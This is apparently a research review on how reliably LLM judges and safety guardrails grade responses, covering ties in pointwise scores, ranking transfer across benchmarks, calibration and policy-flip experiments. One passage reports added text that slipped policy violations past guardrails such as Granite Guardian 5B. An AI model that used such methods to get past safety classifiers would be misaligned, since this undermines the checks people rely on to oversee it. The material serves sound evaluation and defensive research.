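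### Comparing two responses and scoring one

Other studies keep the responses the same and change the judge's task. Liu and colleagues had five judges score each response from 1 to 5. The correct response scored higher than the flawed one in 63.0% of pairs and tied with it in 35.9%. When the judges saw both responses and chose one, they were right 89.0% of the time.

Ties account for almost all of the 26-point difference. The judges scored the wrong response higher in only about 1% of pairs. If a tie counts as half, as it does in the usual measure of pairwise accuracy, the separate scores were 81% accurate and the difference shrinks to 8 points.

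But a tie causes an error when the developer needs a verdict on each response. Two responses with the same score both pass or both fail, whatever the pass mark, so one of the two verdicts must be wrong. With ties in 35.9% of pairs, about 18% of the verdicts would be wrong even if all the others were right.

A finer scale may not prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chat responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers. Its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, while direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. Counting each tie as half an agreement, the scores agreed with the reference labels 60.5% of the time and the comparisons 80.6%.

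When GPT-5 gave two responses the same score but one was better according to the reference labels, its direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate. The judges in *MENLO* also ranked responses better when shown both together.

Comparison has the opposite weakness, since it can produce a winner where there is hardly any difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) chose 29 pairs of good responses and showed each pair 50 times to two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority verdict, and for more than a quarter of the pairs the figure was above 20%. When the judges scored the responses separately on a 10-point scale, the average difference within a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

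Both responses typically scored above 9, so the scale may have left little room to show a real difference. The order of the responses also varied, so some reversals may reflect position bias. Still, a single comparison was weak evidence for many of these pairs. On average, it took 11 repetitions for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials.

These results are consistent with each other. Asking for a comparison reveals real differences that scores miss, but the smaller the difference, the more often chance decides the winner. Landesberg's judge was 66.3% accurate when the reference labels showed a small difference and 94.1% accurate when they showed a large one.

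### What more prompts can't fix

Scores for single responses are noisy, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that averaging over more prompts helps only up to a point. If a judge scores a particular system higher for its clipped style, that bias is present on every prompt, so averaging doesn't remove it.

Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance between systems' true average scores, and let $\sigma_{sj}^2$ be the variance that comes from judges favouring different systems. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the reliability of the averages approaches

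$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

If the two variances are 0.06 and 0.04, reliability cannot exceed 0.6. Adding a second judge would help because the two judges' biases would partly cancel out.

Anand estimated these ceilings from 350,000 judgements, most of them on 42 systems scored from 0 to 5. The panel had nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an old one, so he also gives results for the six current models.

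| Prompts | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 |
| Anand's own selection | 0.929 | 0.746 |

When four judges instead compared each system's responses with those of a fixed baseline, the ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1. Anand writes that the lower end is above every ceiling he measured for separate scores, though the highest ceiling for current judges, 0.929, is only just below it. The comparison used only 11 systems. Without the oldest of them, the estimates are 0.954 and 0.974, and one interval goes down to 0.824. Comparison seems more reliable, but the advantage may be small with current judges and well-chosen prompts.

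The wording of the question also had a large effect. When Anand replaced his general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 10-point scale and supply some reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 with the same systems, prompts and judges. A developer who has to grade responses one at a time can therefore gain a lot from better instructions.

Comparing two responses also introduces a bias toward the one shown first, which can't affect single scores. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Running each comparison in both orders balances this out.

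### Ranking accuracy and the pass mark

A judge that scores every system too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so Anand's formula doesn't count the inflated scores as a mistake. With a fixed pass mark, though, the judge would pass responses that should fail.

Public benchmarks are difficult to apply to specifications mainly because RewardBench and its translations test only ranking, while compliance with a clause depends on a fixed threshold, such as the median score of 6 out of 7 in OpenAI's test suite. High ranking accuracy doesn't show that a judge puts the threshold in the right place.

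Moving the pass mark would solve the problem if the judge were equally generous on all questions, but often it isn't. Suppose a judge scores one compliant answer and one violation for each of 100 patients' questions. On 50 routine questions, it gives the compliant answer 5 and the violation 4. On 50 questions about serious illness, it is harsher and gives the compliant answer 3 and the violation 2. The judge ranks all 100 pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. With a pass mark of 5, it rejects every violation but also 50 compliant answers. With a pass mark of 3, it accepts every compliant answer but also 50 violations. Either way, 150 of the 200 verdicts are right, and no other pass mark does better, so its pointwise accuracy is at most 75%.

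Landesberg found a related split in real scores. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from GPT-5 giving higher scores on prompts that tended to get good answers. Landesberg warns that this agreement doesn't help someone choose the best of several answers to one prompt. It is useful for applying a fixed threshold, because scores then have to mean the same thing from one prompt to the next, but pairwise benchmarks don't measure it.

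Judges apply very different thresholds. Liu and colleagues also had judges classify each response on its own, according to whether it used the conversation correctly, too little or too much. Two people did the same for 100 of the scenarios.

| Grader | Errors recognised | Right responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 26% |
| GLM-5 | 58% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 1% |
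| Average of two people | 76% | 5.5% |

Kimi would give a developer a flood of false alarms, and Qwen would miss most errors. The true rates of catching errors are somewhat higher than measured, because a judge got no credit when it noticed a problem but described it wrongly. For example, across all the scenarios, the judges said that 26.6% of the responses that used the conversation too little had used it too much. A simple verdict of "does not comply" would have been right in those cases.

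Rewording the judges' instructions changed how readily they flagged errors but didn't make them better overall. When Kimi had to find the relevant evidence before deciding, it recognised 71.0% of errors instead of 66.5%, but its false alarms rose from 24.6% to 29.0%. When it first had to fill in a table of which facts applied, it recognised only 60.3% of errors, but its false alarms fell to 16.1%. A developer who edits a judge's prompt therefore has to measure its false alarms and missed violations again.

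### Training on pairs to improve single verdicts

Pairs can still help a judge that grades one response at a time. The deciding feature is much easier to learn from two responses to the same question that are alike except that only one complies. Responses to different questions vary in many ways, so the judge can't tell from their labels which difference decided the verdict.

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, built such pairs automatically:

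1. They start with a response that already has a label saying whether it meets a criterion.
2. A language model writes another response to the same question, intended to have the opposite label.
3. A different model compares the two in both orders, and the pair survives only if both verdicts fit the intended labels.
4. The judge trains on the labelled single responses and the pairs together, then grades only single responses.

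Qwen3-8B was trained separately for each of six criteria, including whether a response contains invented facts and whether a tool call has the right parameters. The table gives the average macro-F1 on single responses.

| Training | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5% |
| Pairs only | 75.9% |
| Single responses only | 87.9% |
| Single responses and pairs | 90.4% |

Combining pairwise examples with labels on single responses gave the best results on all six criteria, so pairwise examples can improve a pointwise judge. But most of the gain came from the labels on single responses. Pairs alone added only 1.4 points and made the judge slightly worse at checking tool calls.

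The researchers explain this result with a theory of joint training, which minimises $wL_{\text{point}} + (1-w)L_{\text{pair}}$, a weighted sum of the judge's errors on single responses and on pairs. In this theory, pairs help if they don't conflict with the verdicts the judge learned from single responses, and if mistakes about the feature that decides the verdict greatly increase the pair loss. Pairs built from the labelled responses themselves are more likely to meet both conditions than a separate collection of pairs.

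These pairs also differ from most pairs in public benchmarks in that one response meets the criterion and the other does not. Training on thousands of pairs in which both responses meet the criterion or both fail it might teach a judge nothing about the threshold for meeting a particular clause.

The trained judge also beat the best untrained frontier model in the study, Gemini 3.6 Flash, by 11.8 points on average, probably because it had learned each dataset's own standard from examples and Gemini had not. The result is therefore of little use to a developer who has just written a clause and has no labelled responses. The hospital would first need people to decide which answers comply, and could then use pairs to get more out of those decisions.

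## Whether a grader's score on one test predicts its score on another

The hospital in Chennai has no labelled answers yet, so its developer might choose a judge from a public leaderboard. The leaderboard could show which judge will do best there (ranking), how often that judge will be right (accuracy), or how far to trust its stated confidence (calibration). A well-calibrated judge is right on about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels.

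Each of these can carry over without the others, as these made-up results show:

| Judge | Accuracy, leaderboard | Accuracy, hospital | Average confidence, leaderboard | Average confidence, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 77% | 92% | 90% |
| B | 88% | 70% | 88% | 87% |
| C | 83% | 64% | 83% | 65% |

The ranking hasn't changed, so the developer would be right to pick judge A. But A now makes mistakes nearly three times as often as it did on the leaderboard, and it is almost as confident as before. Judge C is the least accurate, yet its confidence still roughly matches its accuracy.

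### Stable rankings with falling scores

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a single accuracy figure does not show when a judge fails. They measure accuracy separately under eight conditions. Four test whether the judge notices a particular kind of error: a made-up fact, a reversed logical step, an overclaim or a missing qualification. Three test whether it still picks the right response after a change in style, length or order. The last tests whether its explanation identifies the real error.

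The comparison covered seven judges and six pairwise benchmarks. Only one measure, position robustness, is defined the same way on all six. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it is right both times, so guessing would score 25%. The judges' rankings on this measure correlated at 0.87 on average between benchmarks, ranging from 0.71 to 1.00.

The table shows three of the six. JudgeBench has pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. JudgeBench-Pro adds features meant to mislead the judge. Li and colleagues built the third, JUDGEREVA, by planting errors in correct answers. (The JudgeBench-Pro scores come from subtracting the drops they report.)

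| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | JUDGEREVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 71.4% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 63.1% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3% | 34.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4% | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 11.0% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.8% | 8.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7% | 7.5% | 61.0% |

Judges rank in the same order on JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro, but they all score lower on JudgeBench-Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 15 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 51, which put it below the score for guessing. A developer could not have predicted these drops from the JudgeBench ranking.

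Scores also fell when a different model wrote the errors. GPT-4o wrote the original flawed answers in JUDGEREVA, and Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new ones for 200 of the same questions, with the same kinds of error. All seven judges became less accurate on every kind. On made-up facts, their accuracy fell by 22 to 40 points, even though GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as about equally subtle. The judges ranked in a similar order on both sets for made-up facts (correlation 1.00), logic (0.91) and overclaims (0.84), but not for omissions (0.25).

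### What a correlation over seven judges can show

These figures are Spearman correlations, which compare only the judges' ranks. If $d$ is the difference between a judge's ranks on two tests and $n$ is the number of judges, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With seven judges, this is $1 - \sum d^2/56$. Swapping two neighbouring judges lowers it by only 0.04.

The rank correlation between JudgeBench and JUDGEREVA is 0.71, but it depends on the three weakest judges, which hold the same places on both tests. Among the other four, the correlation is −0.6. The two Gemini models lead on JudgeBench and the two Claude models lead on JUDGEREVA, with each of the four moving two places between the tests.

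If two benchmarks had the same three judges at the bottom, but the order within those three and among the rest were random, the correlation between the benchmarks would still average 0.75. When two benchmarks correlate at about this level, a developer can therefore use scores on one to rule out weak judges, but not to choose among strong ones.

Seven judges is also a small sample. If we treat them as a random sample, a correlation of 0.87 between two benchmarks has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.98. Averaging over 15 pairs of benchmarks narrows this interval less than averaging 15 independent estimates would, because the same seven judges appear in every pair.

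### Errors of omission

Li and colleagues say that rankings on content carry over only partly, but they don't report correlations between benchmarks for these conditions. A rough calculation from their published accuracies gives correlations between JUDGEREVA and JudgeBench of about 0.74 for factual errors and 0.94 for logical errors. Neither is lower than the 0.71 for position robustness on the same two benchmarks, so these figures don't show that content rankings carry over less well than position robustness. JudgeBench doesn't label types of error, so the calculation uses its knowledge questions as a substitute for factual errors and its reasoning questions for logical ones.

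There is better evidence that a judge that is good at noticing one kind of error is not necessarily good at noticing another. On JUDGEREVA, the ranking of judges on omissions is nearly the reverse of their ranking on made-up facts (correlation −0.86). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 97%, but the least accurate on omissions, at 86%. GPT-4o-mini was the least accurate overall, at 71%, but scored 95% on omissions.

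A preference for longer answers may explain some of this. Deleting a qualification usually shortens an answer, so a judge that favours length would pick the complete answer even without detecting the omission. GPT-4o-mini seems to favour length. When Li and colleagues padded the flawed answers to about twice their length, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly on both the plain and the padded version of only 51% of pairs, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

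This matters for the hospital because an assistant breaks the same-day-visit rule by leaving something out. GPT-4o-mini's 95% might not carry over to judging one answer at a time, where there is no second, longer answer to prefer.

### Judges in three subjects

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. One conversation in each pair contains a single flaw from a list of seven, such as contradicting an earlier answer or refusing a question that the source document answers. A judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw.

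Tang and colleagues then rate the judges with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating each attempt as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge wins if it gets the pair right, and a pair that many judges get wrong receives a high difficulty rating. They report the ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, so a judge rated 400 points above a pair has a 91% chance of getting it right.

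They conclude that judges' skill is largely the same across the three subjects. The judges' published ratings support this, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 between subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and GPT-5.5 second in all three, and the same three judges came last each time. Ranks in the middle varied more. GPT-5.4 ranked tenth on machine learning and fifth on finance, though the intervals around its ratings are wide enough for chance to explain the difference.

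The ratings don't show whether accuracy was the same. Tang and colleagues removed both the pairs on which every judge agreed and the 5% of pairs with the highest difficulty ratings, so even raw accuracy on the remaining pairs would not represent accuracy on the original set.

Changing the model that wrote the conversations affected the ranking more than changing the subject did, though only for two judges. GPT-5.5 wrote the original conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order (correlation 0.98). A developer should therefore discount a judge's rank on a benchmark that the same model helped to write.

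*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* found that, in mathematics, most judges trained on older models' answers had trouble grading newer models' answers. Training on newer models' answers and grading older ones was easier. All the judges lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training.

Changing the format also reordered the judges. On a sample of 100 pairs, Tang and colleagues had the judges score each conversation separately instead of comparing the two. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.81 with the pairwise ranking, lower than any of the correlations between subjects, although the smaller sample may explain some of the difference.

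### Small judges on mathematics and general reasoning

Accuracy levels varied much more in *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a study of 16 small judges with up to 14 billion parameters. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and a language model's solution, then classified the solution as correct or incorrect. A program produced the trusted labels by comparing the solution's final answer with the reference.

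When the judges had to answer within 10 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9% on mathematics but 58.7% on general reasoning, which covers common sense and popular misconceptions. That gap was 37 points, compared with around 10 for Phi-4 and the Qwen 3 family. Laddha and colleagues suggest that Qwen 2.5's training concentrated on mathematics.

Some of the gap comes from the tight limit on the length of the judge's answer. When Qwen2.5-7B was allowed up to 8,192 tokens to reason, its accuracy across all eight datasets rose from 77.5% to 86.6%. Most of that gain must have come from the datasets outside mathematics, because its mathematics score had little room to improve. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test that asks what a pronoun refers to. On mathematics, however, 8 of the 13 judges tested with both limits did better with the short one.

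The share of correct solutions in each dataset may also contribute. The two models that wrote the solutions solved 95% and 82% of the problems in GSM8K, one of the mathematics datasets. A judge that called every solution correct would therefore score about 89% there, and less on any dataset with more wrong solutions. The share of correct solutions can't explain why Phi-4's score fell so much less than Qwen2.5-7B's on the same solutions, but a difference in leniency could. Each judge's sensitivity and specificity on each dataset would show whether it does.

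The ranking also changed when the judges rated quality instead of correctness. Phi-4 was the best of the 16 at deciding whether solutions were correct and at matching people's ratings of summaries, but it came ninth at rating 80 conversations from MT-Bench. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same model with extra training in reasoning, came first on those conversations.

The trusted scores for those conversations came from two large language models, not people. Phi-4 ranked low because its ratings differed from those models' ratings, which doesn't necessarily mean that its ratings were worse.

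### Guardrails under different policies

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on cases from eight domains, including social media, finance, law and computer code. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents. For each rule, a language model wrote examples that break it and similar examples that comply. The study is unusually relevant to new clauses because the labelling rule changes along with the domain.

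Kang and colleagues conclude that guardrails specialise by domain. The table lists the F1 scores of the six guardrails that did best on messaging, a social media category.

| Guardrail | Messaging | Finance | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 76.8% | 85.9% | 49.0% |
| WildGuard | 76.0% | 86.5% | 55.0% |
| MDJudge 2 | 73.7% | 76.9% | 56.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 73.3% | 75.4% | 63.5% |
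| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1% | 90.4% | 63.8% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 69.5% | 85.0% | 64.0% |

On code, the six guardrails rank in exactly the reverse order. Yet across all 19 guardrails, the correlation between rankings is 0.80 for messaging and code, and 0.92 for messaging and finance. These correlations stay high because several guardrails did badly almost everywhere.

All 19 guardrails also scored below 67% on code, the score a guardrail would get on this evenly balanced benchmark by flagging everything.

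A guardrail's scores can also be stable because they are uniformly poor. LlamaGuard 3 1B had the steadiest results in the study, between 46.0% and 51.8% in every category. It caught about half of the violations and about half of its flags were right, which is what random guessing would achieve.

LlamaGuard 4 scored between 62% and 66% on social media but 5.3% on rules from the EU's AI Act, where it caught only 3.8% of violations. With a rate that low, it probably didn't classify most of these cases as the kind of thing it should flag, which would be a failure to apply the new rules rather than to understand the subject.

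Ordinary scores were also poor predictors of how guardrails would cope with deliberate attacks. WildGuard and Granite Guardian 5B had similar F1 scores on finance. Kang and colleagues then took violations that both had caught and added text designed to get them past a guardrail. The added text got 4% of the finance cases past WildGuard and 84% past Granite Guardian 5B.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

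Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different measurements. Tang and colleagues report a stable ranking, while the other two studies emphasise changes in accuracy or F1. The guardrails' overall ranking was also fairly stable, but the reversal among the six leaders on code and the large gaps among small judges still need explaining.

Differences in model strength don't fully explain these results. In *RankJudge*, the weakest judges kept their places across subjects just as the strongest did, so a stable ranking doesn't require strong judges. Qwen2.5-7B had excellent accuracy on mathematics but still dropped sharply elsewhere. Stronger models may still have smaller gaps on average, but none of the three studies isolates that effect.

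The choice of domains probably matters more. The three subjects in *RankJudge* are all technical, and every conversation explains a source document. They have more in common than mathematics problems and common-sense questions do, or than threatening messages and insecure programs do.

The studies also used different kinds of labels. Tang and colleagues used the same seven flaws in every subject, and a judge can often spot an evasive or contradictory answer without knowing much biology or finance. Kang and colleagues used different rules in each domain, which may be why the ranking of their leading guardrails changed. But large gaps can also occur when the rule stays the same, as they did for the small judges, which always decided whether an answer was correct.

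These studies changed too many things at once to distinguish between the explanations. A new study could do this with the software behind *RankJudge*, by keeping the same judges and documents but giving each subject its own list of flaws. If the ranking of the leading judges then changed, the labelling rule would be the likely cause.

Until then, the hospital's case looks more like the guardrail study, because its developer has written a new rule. A leaderboard can help the developer discard weak judges, but they would need labelled answers to choose among the rest.

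### Reusing confidence thresholds and corrections

A confidence threshold chosen in one setting may not be safe to reuse in another, even if the judge's accuracy is the same, because its calibration can differ. Suppose a judge gives half its verdicts with 95% confidence and half with 65%. If those halves are right 95% and 65% of the time in one setting, and both are right 80% of the time in another, overall accuracy is 80% in each. But a threshold that accepts only the 95% confidence verdicts would let through 5% errors in the first setting and 20% in the second.

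| Confidence | Share right, leaderboard | Share right, hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 65% | 65% | 80% |
| All verdicts | 80% | 80% |

The transfer gap is zero, but 20% of the confident verdicts a developer automatically accepts would be wrong, instead of 5%. The error rate among accepted answers also rose in the study of decision models, where a threshold set in English let through twice as many errors in Tamil.

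Corrections for a judge's known error rates can fail in a similar way. Li and colleagues tried a standard correction on JUDGEREVA:

$$\text{corrected} = \frac{\text{raw} + q_0 + (-1)}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the judge's accuracies on the whole benchmark for each position of the better response, and the raw figure is its accuracy on one type of error. Of the 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 100%. The correction raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on omissions from 95% to 174%.

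Li and colleagues explain that the individual error types were easier than the whole benchmark. For example, if a judge is right on 75% of all pairs in either position and 90% of pairs of one type, the formula gives $(0.90 + 0.75 - 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 - 1) = 130\%$. It would give exactly 100% for a type of average difficulty, however bad the judge was. The formula is a correction meant to estimate how common something is, not how accurate a judge is.

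A developer can properly use the same formula to estimate how often an assistant breaks a rule, with the judge's flag rate as the raw figure, its specificity as $q_0$ and its sensitivity as $q_1$. For the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the formula converts a flag rate of 9.25% to the true violation rate of 5%.

But the correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same in the new setting. If its specificity at the hospital were 0.90, it would flag 14% of responses, and a developer who still used 0.95 would estimate that 10.6% were violations, more than twice the true rate.

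## Experiments that change the rule

Kang and colleagues changed both the rules and the subject, and in two tests Pham and colleagues changed both the rules and the format. A cleaner experiment keeps the response fixed and changes only the rule. The correct verdict then changes with the rule, as it can when a developer writes a new clause. Such experiments are the closest controlled evidence on clauses that no benchmark covers, although most of their rules come from researchers rather than a published specification.

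### How a flip pair works

Suppose a patient asks how much paracetamol an adult can take, and the assistant correctly replies that the limit is 4 grams in 24 hours. This reply complies with the rule at a hospital that allows its assistant to state standard doses of over-the-counter medicines, but violates the rule at a hospital that forbids its assistant to state any dose. The two cases form a flip pair, in which the same response has opposite correct verdicts under two different rules.

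A grader that ignores the rule and checks only whether the reply is medically sound passes the reply both times, so it gets one verdict right and one wrong. It can't do better on any flip pair, because it always gives the same verdict twice.

Its overall accuracy can still be high. Suppose a test set has 100 replies, and the grader judges each one under both rules. For 80 replies, the correct verdict is the same under both rules because the reply states either no dose or a dangerous one. The other 20 are flip pairs.

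| Grader | Right on the 80 other replies | Right on the 20 flip pairs | Overall accuracy | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rule | 160 of 160 | 20 of 40 | 90% | 0 of 20 |
| Reads the rule but makes more mistakes | 140 of 160 | 36 of 40 | 88% | 17 of 20 |

The grader that ignores the rule scores better on overall accuracy, but it would be useless to a hospital that had just changed its policy. The last column shows this failure, because it counts only pairs where both verdicts are right. Random guessing would score 25% there, so a grader that scores far below 25% is giving the same verdict whatever the rule, rather than guessing.

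### Deleting the rule that a conversation breaks

Removing a rule is the simplest way to make a flip pair. Li, Zhao and Xiao (*LPG*, 2026) did this with DynaBench, a set of conversations that each come with their own list of rules. The lists average about 14 rules, and the longest has 91. Graders saw each conversation with the full list, with no list, and with a list that lacked only the rules the conversation broke. In the last case, the correct verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe".

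The test covered Qwen3-4B, the same model with reasoning switched on, and DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail trained to apply whatever rules the user supplies.

| Grader | F1 with the full list | Changed to "safe" after the broken rule was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% |

The specialist did worst. Reasoning helped, though the 64% for plain Qwen3-4B may be too high. With the full list, that model caught few violations, so if the rate counts every "safe" verdict after the deletion, part of the 64% comes from conversations the model had already judged safe.

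When the whole list of rules was missing, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and F1 fell below 6% for all three graders, because they passed almost everything. If DynaGuard simply flagged whatever matched a fixed idea of harm, it would still have flagged the worst conversations. It seems to need some rules before it flags anything, even if they are the wrong ones. It may apply a similar rule too broadly, or treat the presence of a list as a sign that something is wrong. Some of its flags may be correct, since another rule in a long list could cover the same behaviour.

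Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules, which should not affect the verdicts. On a second dataset, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B lost 2.8 points without reasoning and none with it, while another guardrail, GuardReasoner-3B, gained 6.4. Depending on the grader, 66% to 89% of verdicts stayed the same across orderings. Inserting a new clause near the top of a long specification could therefore change the verdicts on old clauses too.

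The researchers then trained a guardrail, LPG, on 40,000 examples with freshly sampled and shuffled rule lists, so that it couldn't memorise rules or their positions. They tested it on DynaBench and on an altered version with many lists shuffled and some violated rules deleted. LPG scored 73.9% on the original and 72.2% on the altered version, while DynaGuard-4B fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. The training seems to have prevented a similar drop in LPG, but it didn't make LPG especially good at applying new rules. On PolicyGuardBench, which contains action logs from web agents and wasn't used in LPG's training, LPG had an F1 of 77.9%, while GPT-4o reached 87.8% with no special training.

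### The same image under two policies

The largest set of flip pairs concerns images. A photograph of a boxing match is acceptable under a social media policy that exempts combat sports but not under a school policy that bans them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark of 2,000 cases like this. It uses only 265 images, 262 of which appear with both verdicts.

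To label the cases, three models first answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a combat sport or a real weapon. A program then applied the policy to the majority answers. Those answers don't depend on the policy, so any change in an image's correct verdict comes from a change in the policy. For each case, the grader receives seven policies at once, one per category of risk, and should block the image if it violates any of them.

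To compute the paired score, Song and colleagues grouped cases by image and category, found every pair with opposite correct verdicts, and counted a pair only if the grader got both right. They trained their own guardrail, PolicyShiftGuard, on 16 of the policies and held out the other 12. All of the policies were new to the other graders, so for them the split only shows whether one set is harder.

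| Grader | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Paired score, familiar | Paired score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.1% | 52.3% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 42.7% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% | 45.4% | 55.9% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6% | 61.1% | 79.0% | 50.5% |
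| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 73.8% | 70.4% |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | – | – |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an average F1 of 59.2% and an average paired score of 3.2%. Song and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model recognises risky images but doesn't adapt to the policy. They are right that it doesn't adapt, since guessing would give a far higher paired score. But the F1 doesn't show that it recognises risky images, since a grader that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67% here.

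The general models did better, but the best of them got only about half of the pairs right. Size helped, with Qwen2.5-VL averaging 4.8% at 7 billion parameters and 27.4% at 72 billion. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 18.6% to 29.8%.

The smaller version of PolicyShiftGuard was 25.5 points less accurate on held-out policies than on familiar ones, and the larger version was 16.4 points less accurate. People, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all did slightly better on the held-out policies, so those cases don't seem inherently harder. The drop is probably due to the unfamiliar rules, though the mix of subjects also changed, with nudity making up 39% of the familiar cases and 7% of the held-out ones. The larger version's paired score fell by only 3.4 points, possibly because that score gives every combination of image and category the same weight, however many policies it appears under.

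Part of PolicyShiftGuard's training targeted flip pairs directly. Let $s_{\text{block}}$ be the model's score for the verdict "unsafe" under the policy that blocks an image, and $s_{\text{pass}}$ its score for the same verdict under the policy that allows it. The training adds a penalty of

$$\max\left(0,\; m - (s_{\text{block}} - s_{\text{pass}})\right)$$

which disappears only when the first score exceeds the second by a margin $m$. Zangooei and colleagues trained a judge on two responses under one criterion, and this method uses one image under two policies. The pairs came from a third set of policies that appears in neither test. They raised the larger model's paired score on held-out policies from 57.5% to 70.4%, but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1% to 73.8%. The smaller model gained nothing on held-out policies. With the same extra data but no penalty, the larger model's average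 F1 was 59.2% instead of 76.9%, so seeing more policies was not enough.

### Training under one policy and testing under five

SafeEditBench also uses images, and tests what happens when a grader overfits to one policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 62 unsafe images and had a model edit out the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the originals and the edited copies under five policies, ranging from L1, which permits everything, to L5, which bans even a kiss.

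The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B under a single policy and tested it under all five. Nothing violates L1, so the L1 column shows accuracy, and the others show F1.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 20.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Labelled examples, L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Labelled examples, L4 | 62.7% | 14.6% | 41.0% | 73.7% | 58.4% |
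| Labelled examples, L5 | 40.7% | 19.2% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 84.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, L5 | 42.4% | 18.4% | 37.8% | 71.6% | 72.9% |

Piao and colleagues conclude that guardrails can't generalise across policies. The L1 row has the most dramatic results, but they are weak evidence because every training example had the same label and the model learned to answer "safe" every time. The L5 row is more informative. There, training on labelled examples raised the score by 14 points under L5, lowered it by 7 under L1, and changed the other scores by less than 4. Learning one policy therefore helped little with the others, but didn't severely harm performance on them. Reinforcement learning changed the scores less, even under the policy used for training.

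Piao and colleagues also report that models do worst under counterintuitive policies such as L1 and L5, and suggest that built-in ideas of safety conflict with the written rule. The F1 scores don't show that pattern. The untrained model scored 70.3% under L5 and only 37.4% under L3, which the researchers class as conventional.

The share of images that are violations explains the pattern better. If that share is $p$, a grader that flags every image has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. Under L5, where 59% of images are violations, that is 74%, more than the untrained model achieved. Another model, GLM-4V-9B, passed no images under L1. Its scores under L2 to L5 were 14.7%, 27.5%, 68.0% and 73.4%, which rise in almost the same way as Qwen's. If it flagged nearly everything under those rules too, these are roughly the scores a grader gets by flagging every image.

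The L1 column is better evidence for built-in ideas of safety, because the untrained model flagged more than half of the images under a policy that allowed them all. However, the policy makes an exception for speech that crosses into incitement or harassment, and a broad reading of that exception might explain some of the flags.

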